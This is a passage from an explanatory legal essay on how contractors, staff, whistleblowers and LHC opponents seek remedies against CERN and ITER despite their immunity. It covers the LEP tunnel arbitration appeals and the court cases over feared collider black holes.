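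CERN asked its host states for a solution in January 2003. France needed the European Commission's permission to make an agreement in this area and received it only in March 2010, after the EU had adopted a new regulation for such cases. On 18 October 2010, France and Switzerland amended their 1965 convention on the site and signed a second agreement with CERN on how to apply the change.

Under the new system, a contract that involves work on both sides of the border follows the law of the country where most of the work is likely to take place, so a firm cannot get the cheaper law by moving its own offices across the border. CERN works out where most of the work will be before it invites bids, and might do so by comparing floor areas for a cleaning contract or counting lifts for a lift maintenance contract. If 70% of the offices in a cleaning contract are in France, the firm has to apply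 French rules to everyone it assigns to the contract, even a cleaner who works only on the Swiss side. The chosen law applies until the contract ends and normally binds subcontractors too, unless they work on only one side of the border.

The rule covers minimum pay, working hours, holidays, safety, temporary work, the protection of young workers and pregnant women, and discrimination. Hiring, dismissal, staff representation, tax and social insurance still follow the ordinary rules, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation du protocole d'amendement de la convention* (2012), the French bill to approve the change. So if the firm dismisses the cleaner, her lawyer may have to work out separately which law governs her dismissal and which governed her wages.

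French and Swiss labour inspectors can inspect the whole site together, and the country whose law applies to the contract prosecutes any offences by the firm. The unions had wanted a single labour law for the site, but accepted that French and Swiss rules differed too much for the two countries to agree on one soon. Geneva's union federation had reservations about the compromise but recognised it as an improvement.

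The agreements help contractors' workers mainly by making clear what their employer owes them. One weakness is that CERN itself decides where most of the work will be. If a union thinks CERN counted the wrong buildings and so put a contract under the less generous law, it can complain to the Swiss or French authorities, but CERN could plead immunity if the union sued it over the choice. CERN must use objective and quantifiable criteria, which limits this risk because the authorities can check the figures.

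At ITER the question hardly arises, because the whole site is in France. A welder employed by a contractor can sue that contractor in a French labour court. But if he claims that ITER was his real employer, he will face the same problem that Waite and Kennedy did with the European Space Agency.

### Rejected applicants and staff unions

Outside job applicants cannot bring a complaint to ILOAT, as Klausecker found when the European Patent Office turned him down. The tribunal can hear someone who already works for CERN and applies for another contract there, like the man who won in 2010. An outsider with the same grievance has no contract and no right to CERN's internal appeal. An outside applicant who alleged discrimination could ask CERN for arbitration, since the Protocol's promise of a settlement procedure is not limited to contract disputes, but CERN could refuse.

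Unions cannot bring complaints to ILOAT in their own name. At CERN, the Staff Association represents personnel on a ten-member committee and appoints half of its members. The committee discusses any general change to working conditions and tries to reach a common position. If the association fails to persuade the Director-General, it cannot ask a court to decide. CERN must consult one of the joint boards before dismissing the association's elected representatives for poor performance or misconduct, but the board's advice is not binding.

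The Staff Association can still support individual members who bring complaints, which helps explain the mass filings. If CERN changes everyone's pay, hundreds of employees can each challenge their own payslip. This is a clumsy substitute for a collective claim, and the association has asked CERN to allow joint requests for review and joint appeals. A few test cases would achieve much the same if CERN agreed in advance to apply the result to everyone.

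### Whistleblowers at CERN

According to an older CERN FAQ, the organization had no official whistleblowing policy, but people could report violations in confidence to their superiors or to internal audit. CERN brought its rules together in a single policy dated 17 June 2025 (CERN, 2025). It has since launched a reporting line for suspected misconduct, which people can use instead of going to their managers. According to CERN's *Whistleblowing* page, they can also contact a new internal investigations service or the head of human resources.

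Contractors' employees have some access to these procedures. Under CERN's *Anti-Harassment Policy*, anyone who works at CERN or on its behalf can make a formal harassment complaint. A contractor's security guard could therefore make such a complaint against a CERN manager, even though she could not appeal to CERN against a decision by her own employer.

CERN's *Whistle-blowing* page prohibits retaliation against people who report in good faith, and says offenders may face disciplinary action. Anyone who suffers retaliation can turn to the head of human resources or use the reporting line again. Both are internal to CERN, which is a problem if the person retaliating is senior. An employee could eventually challenge a retaliatory dismissal before ILOAT, but might wait years for a judgment.

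Whistleblower organisations doubt that the tribunal protects people well enough even then. In February 2025 it dismissed a claim by Francesco Zambon, a former WHO official who said the organisation had retaliated against him after he reported inappropriate conduct. In Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*, six groups, including Transparency International, expressed "deep concern and disappointment". Their reaction is not surprising, since they campaign for whistleblowers, but the case shows that a retaliation claim can fail even with strong outside support.

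Going to the press is riskier than using the internal channels. As of 2016, CERN's Staff Rules required all personnel, including visiting scientists, to get the Director-General's written permission before expressing personal opinions on matters connected with CERN's operation or activities. This requirement continued for three years after they left. Statements directly about CERN's scientific work were exempt from a related rule on public communications, so a physicist could discuss her results but probably not poor safety management.

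The same rules required permission to answer questions from a court or public authority about CERN's work. The Director-General could refuse only if CERN's interests or proper functioning required it, but the duty to ask permission had no time limit. An organisation has good reasons to control who speaks for it, but it is harder to see why a retired engineer should need its consent to answer a prosecutor, particularly when CERN's treaties oblige it to help the authorities administer justice.

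### Whistleblowers at ITER

A person who sees a safety problem at ITER can report it to the French nuclear regulator. Safety concerns therefore have a better outlet than most other complaints, because the regulator is independent of ITER's management. But if ITER dismissed one of its engineers for contacting the regulator, she would have to use ITER's own procedures and then go to ILOAT. A welder dismissed by a contractor for making the same report could instead ask a French labour court to annul the dismissal under French whistleblower law.

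Outside reviewers have also criticised ITER's management. The ITER Agreement requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor of the organisation's management every two years. The 2013 assessment, led by the American research manager William Madia, was highly critical and recommended bringing forward the change of Director-General. A new Director-General took over in 2015. Reviews like this can change how an organisation works, but they do not decide whether a manager treated a particular employee unfairly.

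Michel Claessens, a former head of communications at ITER, told a European Parliament committee in early 2022 that ITER's management ruled by fear. This is one former employee's account, and the committee had no power to investigate ITER as it could an EU body. The committee was mainly responsible for overseeing Fusion for Energy, the EU agency in Barcelona that supplies Europe's share of the reactor.

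Staff of the ITER Organization and Fusion for Energy, which people often confuse, have very different rights. Fusion for Energy's employees work under the EU's staff rules, which require them to report serious wrongdoing and protect them if they do so in good faith. They can take a dispute to the EU's General Court and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Two engineers working on the same vacuum vessel sector, one for each employer, would therefore take the same complaint of retaliation to different courts, and only the Fusion for Energy engineer could appeal.

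## What can a contractor do when it has a claim against CERN?

A firm with a claim against CERN has to rely on the arbitration clause in its contract, because it has no permanent tribunal like ILOAT. The clause sends disputes to private judges whose decision, called an award, binds both sides. If the arbitration goes badly, the firm has very few other options. Most arbitrations between international organisations and private parties are confidential (Reinisch, 2023, *Arbitrating disputes with international organisations and some access to justice issues*), so few are known in any detail. One exception is a dispute over the tunnel that now houses the LHC, which is known because the contractors spent years trying to get a court or government to step in.

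### The tunnel and the first award

In April 1982 CERN invited bids to build a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel, three quarters of it under France, for the Large Electron-Positron Collider, the LHC's predecessor. A consortium of five companies from France, Italy, Spain, Germany and Switzerland won the contract and signed it in February 1983. The consortium, called Eurolep or the Fougerolle group (after its French member), had 48 months to do the work.

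The work ran into difficulties from the start, and the consortium had to bring in subcontractors. It asked CERN to cover the extra costs, but the two sides could not agree. In May 1986 the consortium began arbitration, claiming CHF 430 million, including about CHF 28.3 million for the subcontractors' work.

Under CERN's standard conditions of 1975, three arbitrators had to decide within three months of their chair's appointment, unless both sides agreed to more time. The final award came on 27 December 1991, more than five years after the request. It ordered CERN to pay CHF 44.6 million plus interest, about a tenth of the claim. CERN presumably paid, since the later proceedings concerned only the subcontractors' costs.

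The arbitrators rejected the claim for those costs. The subcontractors had no contract with CERN and were not parties to the arbitration. The consortium had declared their claims to be its own, but had not really made them part of its case. The arbitrators added that the claim would have failed anyway, because without the subcontracts they could not tell how much the consortium owed.

The consortium was partly to blame for this. In 1987 it told the arbitrators that the subcontractors' invoices were one of its own expenses, a claim it could base on its own contract with CERN. In 1991 it argued instead that the subcontractors had suffered a loss and would not be paid if the claim failed, so it had to explain why CERN owed them anything.

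### Why no court would review the award

The consortium asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (the Federal Tribunal) to annul this part of the award, arguing that the arbitrators had wrongly declined jurisdiction. This is one of the few grounds on which Swiss courts review international awards, so the court could have examined the complaint if the dispute had been with an ordinary company. Because it was with CERN, the court declared the appeal inadmissible in December 1992.

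In the ruling, published as *118 Ib 562*, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court explained that a state gives up its immunity by accepting an arbitration clause, but an international organisation does not. National courts can intervene in an organisation's arbitration only if the organisation waives its immunity, its headquarters agreement allows them to intervene, or it has agreed that national law will govern the arbitration. CERN had not agreed to be governed by national law. Its standard clause used Zurich's code of civil procedure to fill gaps, but only by analogy, and in this case the parties had replaced that provision with general principles of procedure.

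The court described arbitration as CERN's side of a bargain, offered in return for immunity. When the dispute came back to the court in 2004, it listed three scholars who had criticised this ruling:

- Panayotis Glavinis objected to a side remark that Switzerland's arbitration statute might have left the court without jurisdiction in any case. That statute, he argued, was not made for international organisations.
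- Emmanuel Gaillard argued that an organisation which agrees to arbitrate must in good faith be taken to accept the court proceedings that go with arbitration, as a state does.
- Walter Habscheid thought the ruling left CERN's contractors without any legal protection, contrary to Article 24 of the 1955 agreement.

Habscheid's criticism goes too far, since the consortium had just won CHF 44.6 million. Gaillard's is more convincing in general, because a firm that agrees to arbitrate in Geneva might well expect the usual safeguards. It is weaker in this case, because both sides had agreed in the clause to give up any appeal.

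### The second arbitration

The consortium then tried to repair its claim. In August 1993 six subcontractors assigned the consortium whatever claims they had against CERN, and within days the consortium began a second arbitration. CERN objected that the first tribunal had already decided the matter. A majority of the new tribunal disagreed, because the assignments were a new fact.

However, in August 1997 the tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction. Article 24 also applies to private-law disputes outside CERN's contracts, but CERN's arbitration clause did not cover them. The subcontractors had never had a contract with CERN, and their claims did not become contractual when the consortium acquired them. CERN could therefore choose how to settle the dispute, but the majority added that refusing to settle it would violate Article 24.

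Less than three weeks later, the consortium asked for a third arbitration. In March 1998 CERN refused arbitration and any other form of settlement. Four days later the consortium made a fourth request, about an unrelated grievance, its exclusion by CERN from the preliminary selection of firms for the LHC's civil engineering works. CERN refused that request too.

### Diplomatic protection

Since no court would order CERN to arbitrate, the consortium turned to the Swiss government. In November 1998 it asked the foreign ministry to make CERN accept arbitration or some other solution. It later asked for diplomatic protection for its Swiss member, meaning that Switzerland would take up the company's claim as its own. The ministry took two years to reply that it saw no obvious denial of justice. When the consortium insisted on a formal decision, the ministry declared the request inadmissible.

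The consortium appealed to the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet. In its decision of 14 January 2004 (*JAAC 68.78*), the Council agreed that the ministry should have examined the request properly, then examined it itself and rejected it. Nobody has a right to diplomatic protection under international or Swiss law. The government may weigh political considerations, as long as it does not act arbitrarily. It also can grant protection only if there has been a breach of international law, and the Council found that CERN had committed none.

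This put the Federal Council at odds with the second tribunal's majority. The Council took the view that Article 24 does not oblige CERN to arbitrate every claim, because CERN must be able to protect itself against malicious or unjustified ones. It also considered that the consortium could have claimed the costs as its own in the first arbitration, and had lost that chance through a strategic error ("erreur de stratégie").

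The Federal Council also doubted that the assigned claims existed. The subcontractors had never billed CERN, and the consortium had already paid them, so any debt to them was settled before they assigned it. The assignments themselves applied only if a new tribunal found direct relations between CERN and the subcontractors. In an opinion written for the consortium, the Geneva judge François Chaix had proposed several possible legal grounds for a direct claim, but he did not persuade the Federal Council.

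The argument about payment is hard to rebut, but arbitrators normally decide such arguments. Here the Swiss Federal Council, the government of one of CERN's host states, decided it, and considered only whether its own ministry had been arbitrary. CERN had told the Federal Council that it may refuse to arbitrate a manifestly unfounded claim. Such a refusal is tolerable when a claimant is on its third attempt, but if CERN refused a first claim on the same ground, it would be judging its own case.

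### The judgment of July 2004

The consortium went back to the Federal Supreme Court. Swiss law at the time excluded appeals over diplomatic protection, but the court heard this one because Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights required it to. The court ruled against the consortium on every point in its judgment of 2 July 2004, *Access to court and immunity of CERN under Article 6 ECHR* (2004).

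The court interpreted Article 24 in light of Article 6. CERN's contractors lose access to national courts, and Article 24 makes up for this by requiring arbitration or some other suitable procedure. The court cited the Strasbourg ruling in *Beer and Regan*, the companion case to *Waite and Kennedy*, in support. This reading helps contractors in principle, because it measures what CERN offers them against a human right.

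It did not help this consortium because, in the court's view, the consortium had already had access to a tribunal twice. The first tribunal was independent and impartial, and could examine both facts and law. It rejected the claim on formal grounds, but that made no difference to the court. The second tribunal had allowed the consortium to present its claim again with new legal arguments. The court could not examine whether either tribunal had wrongly limited its own jurisdiction, because CERN was immune.

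The judges also accepted that the ministry and the Federal Council had needed more than five years between them. They did not consider the fourth request, because the consortium had told them almost nothing about the selection procedure. The five companies had to pay CHF 20,000 in court costs.

### Did any tribunal decide the subcontractor claims?

The consortium complained that no tribunal had ever ruled on whether CERN should bear the CHF 28.3 million, which is nearly accurate. Neither tribunal worked out what the subcontractors' work was worth or whether CERN was responsible for the extra cost. The first tribunal came closest, when it remarked on the missing subcontracts. However, the second tribunal did interpret the first award as a decision on the merits, because the consortium had lacked standing, meaning that the claims did not belong to it.

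The Federal Supreme Court answered that Article 6 guarantees a chance to put a claim to a tribunal, but not a ruling on its substance. This is fair for the first arbitration, because a claimant in an ordinary court can also lose by suing on the wrong basis and leaving out the documents. The second tribunal had said that the first could have dealt with the costs if the consortium had clearly claimed them as its own.

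The court's reliance on the second arbitration is much less convincing. A tribunal that finds it has no jurisdiction does not give the claimant a hearing on the merits, and neither does a national court that dismisses a case because of immunity.

The reasoning is also circular. The court accepted CERN's immunity because arbitration was available, then relied on that immunity to refuse to check whether the arbitrators had wrongly turned the consortium away. The result was probably not unjust, because the consortium had damaged its own case. But a contractor that pleaded its case perfectly would be in the same position if the tribunal misread the clause.

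### The complaint to Strasbourg

The companies complained against Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights in January 2005. In *Eiffage S.A., et autres c. Suisse* (2009), the court unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible. It emphasised that the companies had chosen to bid for the contract and had freely accepted clear terms that made arbitration the only way to settle disputes. It agreed with the Federal Council that they had chosen a poor strategy at the start and could not make up for it with further requests.

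The companies also argued that CERN had violated Article 24 by refusing the third arbitration. The court replied that private companies cannot rely directly on Article 24 because it belongs to a treaty between Switzerland and CERN. The companies' complaint about CERN's immunity was due within six months of the 1992 ruling, but they filed it more than eleven years late. The Strasbourg court therefore never decided whether Switzerland may refuse all review of an award involving CERN.

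A contractor might now have a better argument on that point. *ECtHR in Semenya v. Switzerland*, by the law firm Homburger, describes a ruling of 10 July 2025 in which the European Court of Human Rights held that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had violated Article 6 by reviewing a sports arbitration award too narrowly in the case of the runner Caster Semenya. The Swiss court does not review awards at all in disputes between CERN and its contractors.

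CERN would reply that athletes must accept arbitration to compete, whereas a construction company can work for someone else. That is true, but firms have little room to negotiate. CERN's *Legal data bank*, a guide for its purchasing staff, provides standard wording for explaining to bidders that disputes go to arbitration, and says that a bid may count as non-compliant if the explanation does not resolve the matter. Semenya's case also did not involve immunity, so the ruling may not help contractors much.

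### What the contracts provide now

CERN kept its own form of arbitration for decades. Under its 2018 conditions, the President of ILOAT chose an arbitrator if one side failed to appoint one, and both sides gave up any appeal. The arbitrators could not award interest, which could be expensive for a contractor who waited five years for an award.

New conditions replaced these in 2023 and were still the latest on CERN's *Documents* page in May 2026. Disputes now go to arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation in Paris. According to Hahnel-Borgeaud's 2023 presentation at CERN, *Revised General conditions of CERN Contracts and Invitations to tender*, the change brought CERN into line with ITER, the European Space Agency and the European Southern Observatory.

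If the Munich pump supplier had signed these conditions, it could ask the ICC to start a case over its unpaid €200,000. If CERN ignored the request, the ICC could appoint an arbitrator in its place, so CERN could no longer block a dispute under the contract by refusing to take part. Three arbitrators would sit in Geneva and apply the contract, using Swiss law where the contract was unclear or did not cover the point. The clause also no longer forbids interest.

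Cost would be a problem. CERN (2023) excludes the ICC's cheaper expedited procedure unless both sides agree to it, and the fees of three arbitrators could use up much of a €200,000 claim. The supplier would also have to keep performing the contract in the meantime.

If CERN said the pumps were defective and the supplier disagreed, either side could first ask for an independent expert, whose findings would be binding. CERN could choose the expert if the two sides could not agree. The supplier would pay unless the expert found that it was not responsible.

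It is unclear whether a Swiss court would now review an award. ICC arbitration in Geneva is more closely connected to Swiss arbitration law than the 1975 procedure was. The new clause also no longer expressly waives appeals, although the ICC's own rules contain a similar waiver. But the clause reserves CERN's international legal status, and the conditions state that nothing in the contract waives its immunity, so CERN could probably prevent a review.

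ITER's terms are similar. Its immunity agreement permits arbitration clauses but doesn't require them, while the ITER Organization's *Settlement of disputes* says that all its contracts must contain one. The agreement requires each clause to name the applicable law and the country where the arbitrators sit. Under ITER Organization conditions, French law governs the interpretation of the contract.

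The main difference is still enforcement. A French court could seize ITER's money to pay an award, whereas in Switzerland the supplier would have to rely on CERN to pay voluntarily. CERN has good reason to pay, because firms would charge more or stop bidding if it ignored awards.

### Subcontractors and rejected bidders

A contractor can avoid the consortium's mistake by claiming its subcontractors' bills as its own costs and submitting the subcontracts as evidence. It also has to warn CERN of any problem promptly and in writing, because under the 2023 conditions it otherwise loses any right to extra money or time for that problem.

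Subcontractors are in a worse position because they have no contract with CERN. If a main contractor goes bankrupt before it pays the firm that lined part of a tunnel, the firm can sue the contractor in a national court, but may recover only a fraction of its bill. The 2023 conditions require contractors to tell their subcontractors that commercial disputes go to arbitration, usually under the same ICC clause. The firm could argue that this is an offer by CERN to arbitrate with it too, but the clause covers disputes "under the Contract", which the firm never signed.

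A company that CERN excludes from bidding has a similar difficulty. The contents list of CERN's 2018 conditions for invitations to tender shows an arbitration clause, so companies that submitted a bid had some procedure available. The clause may not have covered a company that CERN had ruled out in a preliminary selection, which is how CERN excluded the tunnel consortium.

If the unpaid tunnel-lining firm were German and CERN offered it no procedure at all, Germany could take CERN to the international tribunal under the 2004 Protocol. The firm would first have to persuade the German government that its unpaid bill was worth a dispute with CERN.

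## Could a court have stopped the Large Hadron Collider?

People who feared that CERN's new collider would destroy the Earth had no contract with CERN, so they could not use an arbitration clause, as a firm with a claim can. Between 2008 and 2012 they instead asked courts in Switzerland, Germany, Strasbourg and the United States to stop the collider or limit its power. All of them lost. The scientific evidence was strongly against them, but most of the courts decided the cases without considering it.

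### What did people fear?

The LHC makes protons collide head-on at higher energies than any earlier machine. In 2001 physicists calculated that, if space has extra dimensions, these collisions might produce microscopic black holes, perhaps one every second. A black hole is matter squeezed so tightly that nothing close to it, not even light, can escape its gravity. Critics worried that a tiny one might settle inside the Earth, absorb the particles it met and grow until it consumed the planet.

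*The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Johnson (2009), traces the wider controversy to 1999, when Walter Wagner asked *Scientific American* whether a new collider on Long Island, the RHIC, could make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but mentioned another speculative possibility, that it could make strangelets, which are tiny lumps of hypothetical "strange matter". People then feared that a strangelet might convert all the ordinary matter it touched.

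Wilczek and three colleagues reviewed the danger for the RHIC's laboratory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe et al., 1999). They concluded that any strangelets small enough for a collider to make would probably be too unstable to do harm. They also called a collider capable of making dangerous black holes "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. The work on extra dimensions undermined the assurance about black holes two years later.

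### Why physicists think the collider is safe

Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to disappear almost at once. Stephen Hawking argued in 1974 that black holes give off energy, the smallest ones fastest, until nothing is left. Nobody has observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that it was still an open question whether real black holes emit it. Unruh later said physics would have to be very weird for them not to evaporate.

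Another argument works even if Hawking was wrong. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth for billions of years, and some of their collisions have more energy than the LHC's. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the LHC Safety Assessment Group (2008) reasoned that if such collisions could make something dangerous, we would already see the damage. The group estimated that cosmic rays striking the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC research programmes. Busza and colleagues also cited the Moon, whose surface has survived the same bombardment, as evidence against the danger from strangelets.

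The argument has a gap for black holes. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so the products of the collision keep moving very fast, and a tiny black hole might fly straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels out, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to be trapped by the Earth's gravity.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to close this gap. According to Johnson's summary, they first calculated how fast a black hole could grow if it did not evaporate. In a universe with seven dimensions, counting time, the Earth would last at least six billion years, by which point the Sun will probably have swallowed it. With five dimensions, the minimum was 300,000 years.

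Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields can slow incoming cosmic rays so much that the collisions no longer match the LHC's. White dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars, can have the same problem, but the two physicists identified eight with suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If cosmic rays could make black holes capable of destroying a planet, these stars should have vanished long ago.

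The scientific case for safety is strong. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, space would need suitable extra dimensions, the collisions would have to make black holes, Hawking's widely accepted theory that black holes evaporate would have to be wrong, and something would have to explain why the white dwarfs survived.

The collider has also run for years without any such harm. Live Science's *No Planet Eating Black Hole From Atom Smasher Court Says* (2012) noted two years of uneventful research, and since 2015 the LHC has run at close to its full design energy. This refutes some of the critics' specific forecasts. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at Tübingen, had calculated that the world might end a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga had suggested that a black hole might release as much energy every second as 12 megatons of TNT, which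 would have been obvious in Geneva. Uneventful running can't rule out a black hole that takes 300,000 years to grow, so ruling that out still depends on the evidence from the stars.

### Who wrote the safety reviews, and who checked them?

CERN's Director-General commissioned the first LHC safety review, which CERN published in 2003. One of its six authors worked at CERN. The group ruled out danger from black holes by arguing that they would evaporate, so Unruh's doubts about evaporation a year later were a problem for that argument.

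In 2007, after questions from the press and the public, CERN set up the Safety Assessment Group. According to Johnson, all five members came from CERN's own theory division. The group relied heavily on a paper that one of its members, Michelangelo Mangano, had written with Steven Giddings. Giddings worked at the University of California, but CERN had granted him a visiting position in 2006, which he held in 2009.

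CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the Council, checked the new review before its release in 2008. The five scientists who wrote the committee's report included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. Outside CERN, the peer-reviewed journal *Physical Review D* published the white dwarf paper, and Britain's Institute of Physics and the leaders of the American Physical Society's particle physics division endorsed the review. The German parliament's research service also covered the black hole question in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert 2008), which it revised five days before the LHC started up.

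Outsiders did examine the argument, but they could not make CERN answer them. Plaga published two objections in August 2008. Giddings and Mangano replied to the first within 19 days, but by late 2009 they had not answered the second, that black holes smaller than they had assumed might pass through a white dwarf. They may have had a good answer and thought the objection not worth their time, but in court the other side could have asked for that answer.

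### Zürich: dismissed because of immunity

The most direct attempt was a claim against CERN dated 3 June 2008. A German woman named Schröter, who lived in Zürich, told the city's district court that CERN was endangering her life. The court dismissed the case because CERN is immune in Switzerland. It was the only collider lawsuit that failed because of immunity.

Schröter could have asked CERN for arbitration. Johnson knew of no LHC opponent who had done so by late 2009, and he suspected it would be pointless because CERN controls the form of arbitration. He notes that the French agreement requires CERN to submit disputes outside its contracts to arbitration, which is a firmer commitment than the "appropriate" arrangements in the Swiss agreement.

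A refusal from CERN might still have given Schröter an argument for setting its immunity aside. But she wanted a judge in a host state to restrict CERN's main experiment, and a Swiss court would probably have been much more reluctant to allow that than a claim for an unpaid bill.

### Hawaii: no jurisdiction, then no standing

On 21 March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, the reader who had written to a magazine in 1999, sued CERN, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the American laboratory Fermilab in a federal court in Hawaii. They had no lawyer and relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" in advance.

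On 26 September 2008, Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*. She held that her court had no jurisdiction because the LHC was not a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million towards it, less than a tenth of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's Council. Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics.

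Wagner's appeal failed for a different reason. On 24 August 2010, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al*, three Ninth Circuit judges held that he did not have standing, the personal stake required for a federal court to hear his case. They held that a speculative fear was not an injury. Even if it were, they found, the American government had not caused it, and a ruling against that government would not stop the LHC.

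The plaintiffs had named CERN as a defendant, but it never had to defend itself. When CERN did not respond, they asked for a default judgment, and a Swiss diplomat wrote to the court that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how the complaint had been delivered. The appeal judges agreed that the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN and that it was not a party to the case.

Immunity played no part in these rulings, and the American immunity statute did not cover CERN. Johnson therefore thought that a better-prepared plaintiff could have sued CERN in Illinois, where Fermilab processes LHC data for it. This seems optimistic, because any danger would come from the collisions near Geneva rather than the data processing, and the US Supreme Court has since required a closer link between a defendant's local activities and the claim. Even so, an American court was probably the only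 one where CERN might have had to argue the merits without first waiving its immunity.

### Strasbourg: refused without reasons

In late August 2008, two weeks before the collider's planned start-up, a group of critics applied to the European Court of Human Rights. The three main signatories came from Switzerland, Germany and Austria. Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward* reports that they filed against CERN and its 20 member states. Only the complaint against the states had any chance, because CERN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

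The applicants asked for interim measures, which are urgent orders to states while a case is pending. The court refused the request on 29 August, three days after the filing, in a short email that gave no reasons. It is therefore unclear whether the judges doubted the science, their power over CERN or both.

The refusal did not end the case. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the court still had to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life, and a court spokeswoman expected the proceedings to take several years. No judgment appears to have followed. The court rejects many hopeless applications in brief unpublished decisions, and may have done so here.

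### Germany: the courts that reached the substance

Schröter also went to court in Germany, where the 2004 Protocol makes CERN immune. She avoided that immunity by suing the German state. She argued that the state's constitutional duty to protect life required the government to use its rights as a CERN member to limit the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already reached.

The administrative court in Cologne refused an urgent order on 8 September 2008, and the higher administrative court in Münster rejected her appeals that November and December. Both courts found that harm was not sufficiently likely and that the government had properly assessed the risk.

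Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) declined to take her complaint on 18 February 2010, though its general standard was strict. The worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act, and an apocalyptic outcome must be practically impossible according to current science and technology. If scientists cannot rule out a catastrophe that someone has coherently described, the state must take precautions and end any part it has in the risky activity.

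Schröter lost because she had not met the coherence condition. She wanted the government to disprove warnings that she had not properly substantiated. Some of her supporting theories had never appeared in a scientific publication, even in outline. The court added that the size of a feared disaster does not excuse a claimant from explaining how it could happen, because otherwise anyone could block any research project by inventing a warning to fit it. It also held that weighing scientific disputes is the government's task, while judges check whether the government has considered all tenable findings.

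The court ruled the complaint inadmissible, but its reasons concerned the quality of the warning, so the ruling belongs with the rulings on the substance. The judges could consider the danger only because the question was what Germany owed its own people. They did not decide whether Germany has any duty to protect people from an international organisation to which it belongs.

Schröter's last reported defeat was in Münster in October 2012. AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012) quotes the higher administrative court as finding no objective evidence to doubt CERN's safety reports, and finding that she had offered no conclusive evidence. This is the clearest ruling on whether the collider was dangerous. But the court relied on reports that CERN had commissioned, and CERN did not have to defend the case.

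### How should a judge weigh a tiny chance of total loss?

Johnson asks how an American judge, having got past immunity and jurisdiction, could decide whether to halt the LHC until a full trial. Under one common test, the plaintiffs must raise "serious questions", and the harm to them from waiting must be much greater than the harm to CERN from a halt. The end of the world would easily meet the condition about harm. But it would be very difficult for the judge to decide whether the questions were serious, because a judge cannot check the physics, and the hearing could take place as little as ten days after CERN received notice.

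American judges have sometimes stopped an activity merely because it was dangerous. In 1946 a federal appeals court ruled for a railway company that wanted to stop a coal mine from weakening the mountainside above its track. A landslide was unlikely to hit a train, but the court wrote that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that standard would have stopped the LHC, but it would also stop most trains, because running them carries some risk of death.

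Johnson shows that a court could go badly wrong if it instead multiplied the probability of a disaster by the loss and compared the result with the benefits. If human extinction is an infinite loss, the expected loss is zero when the risk is zero but infinite when the risk is one in a trillion. Yet both probabilities are reasonable readings of the conclusion by Giddings and Mangano that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

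Putting a finite value on human extinction does not help much. Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, tried this for the RHIC in 2004. He valued each life at $50,000, multiplied by six billion people and doubled the result to account for future generations, which gave $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion in present value. He assumed a risk of one in ten million a year for ten years, which gave an expected cost of $500 million. The research was worth about $2.1 billion and cost $1.7 billion, so including the risk left the RHIC with a net loss of $100 million.

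Johnson then assumed a somewhat higher value for the research and valued each life at $35,000. The same calculation gave a gain of $1.1 billion. (He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations, but including it still leaves a gain of about $950 million.) Since nobody can say which inputs are right, a judge could reach almost any result this way.

### Can a judge rely on the experts?

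Judges who cannot assess the science themselves usually turn to experts, but Johnson thought expert opinion was a weak basis for a decision about the LHC. Particle physicists depended on large colliders for their careers. They also remembered that the US Congress had cancelled a half-built collider in Texas in 1993, after spending $2 billion. If a court asked only whether particle physicists generally accepted that the LHC was safe, those physicists would in effect be judging their own experiment.

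He also found that the assurances became stronger as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found no significant risk, the Safety Assessment Group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the Scientific Policy Committee wrote of "excluding any possibility" of danger. Experts had made mistakes before. A Cambridge physicist found that two 1999 papers on the RHIC, including the one by Busza and colleagues, contained errors that led them to understate the risk.

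Johnson proposes that the judge examine the people and the process instead of the equations. A court would ask how likely it is that the underlying theory is defective, that the scientists made mistakes, that they were credulous or neglectful, or that bias influenced them. A judge who knows no physics can investigate most of these questions by ordinary means, such as looking at who chose the reviewers.

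The best reply to Johnson's article is in the German constitutional ruling that came shortly after it, although the ruling does not mention him. Almost any new experiment will have supporters with careers at stake and some uncertainty in its theory. If that were enough for a court to intervene, opponents could stop large experiments without coherently explaining the danger. Requiring such an explanation lets courts reject warnings that are merely frightening.

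The argument from infinite loss can also be used against stopping the LHC. The collider might, with some tiny probability, lead to knowledge that one day saves humanity, so by the same reasoning stopping it would carry an infinite expected loss too. A judge could not decide the case by comparing the two losses.

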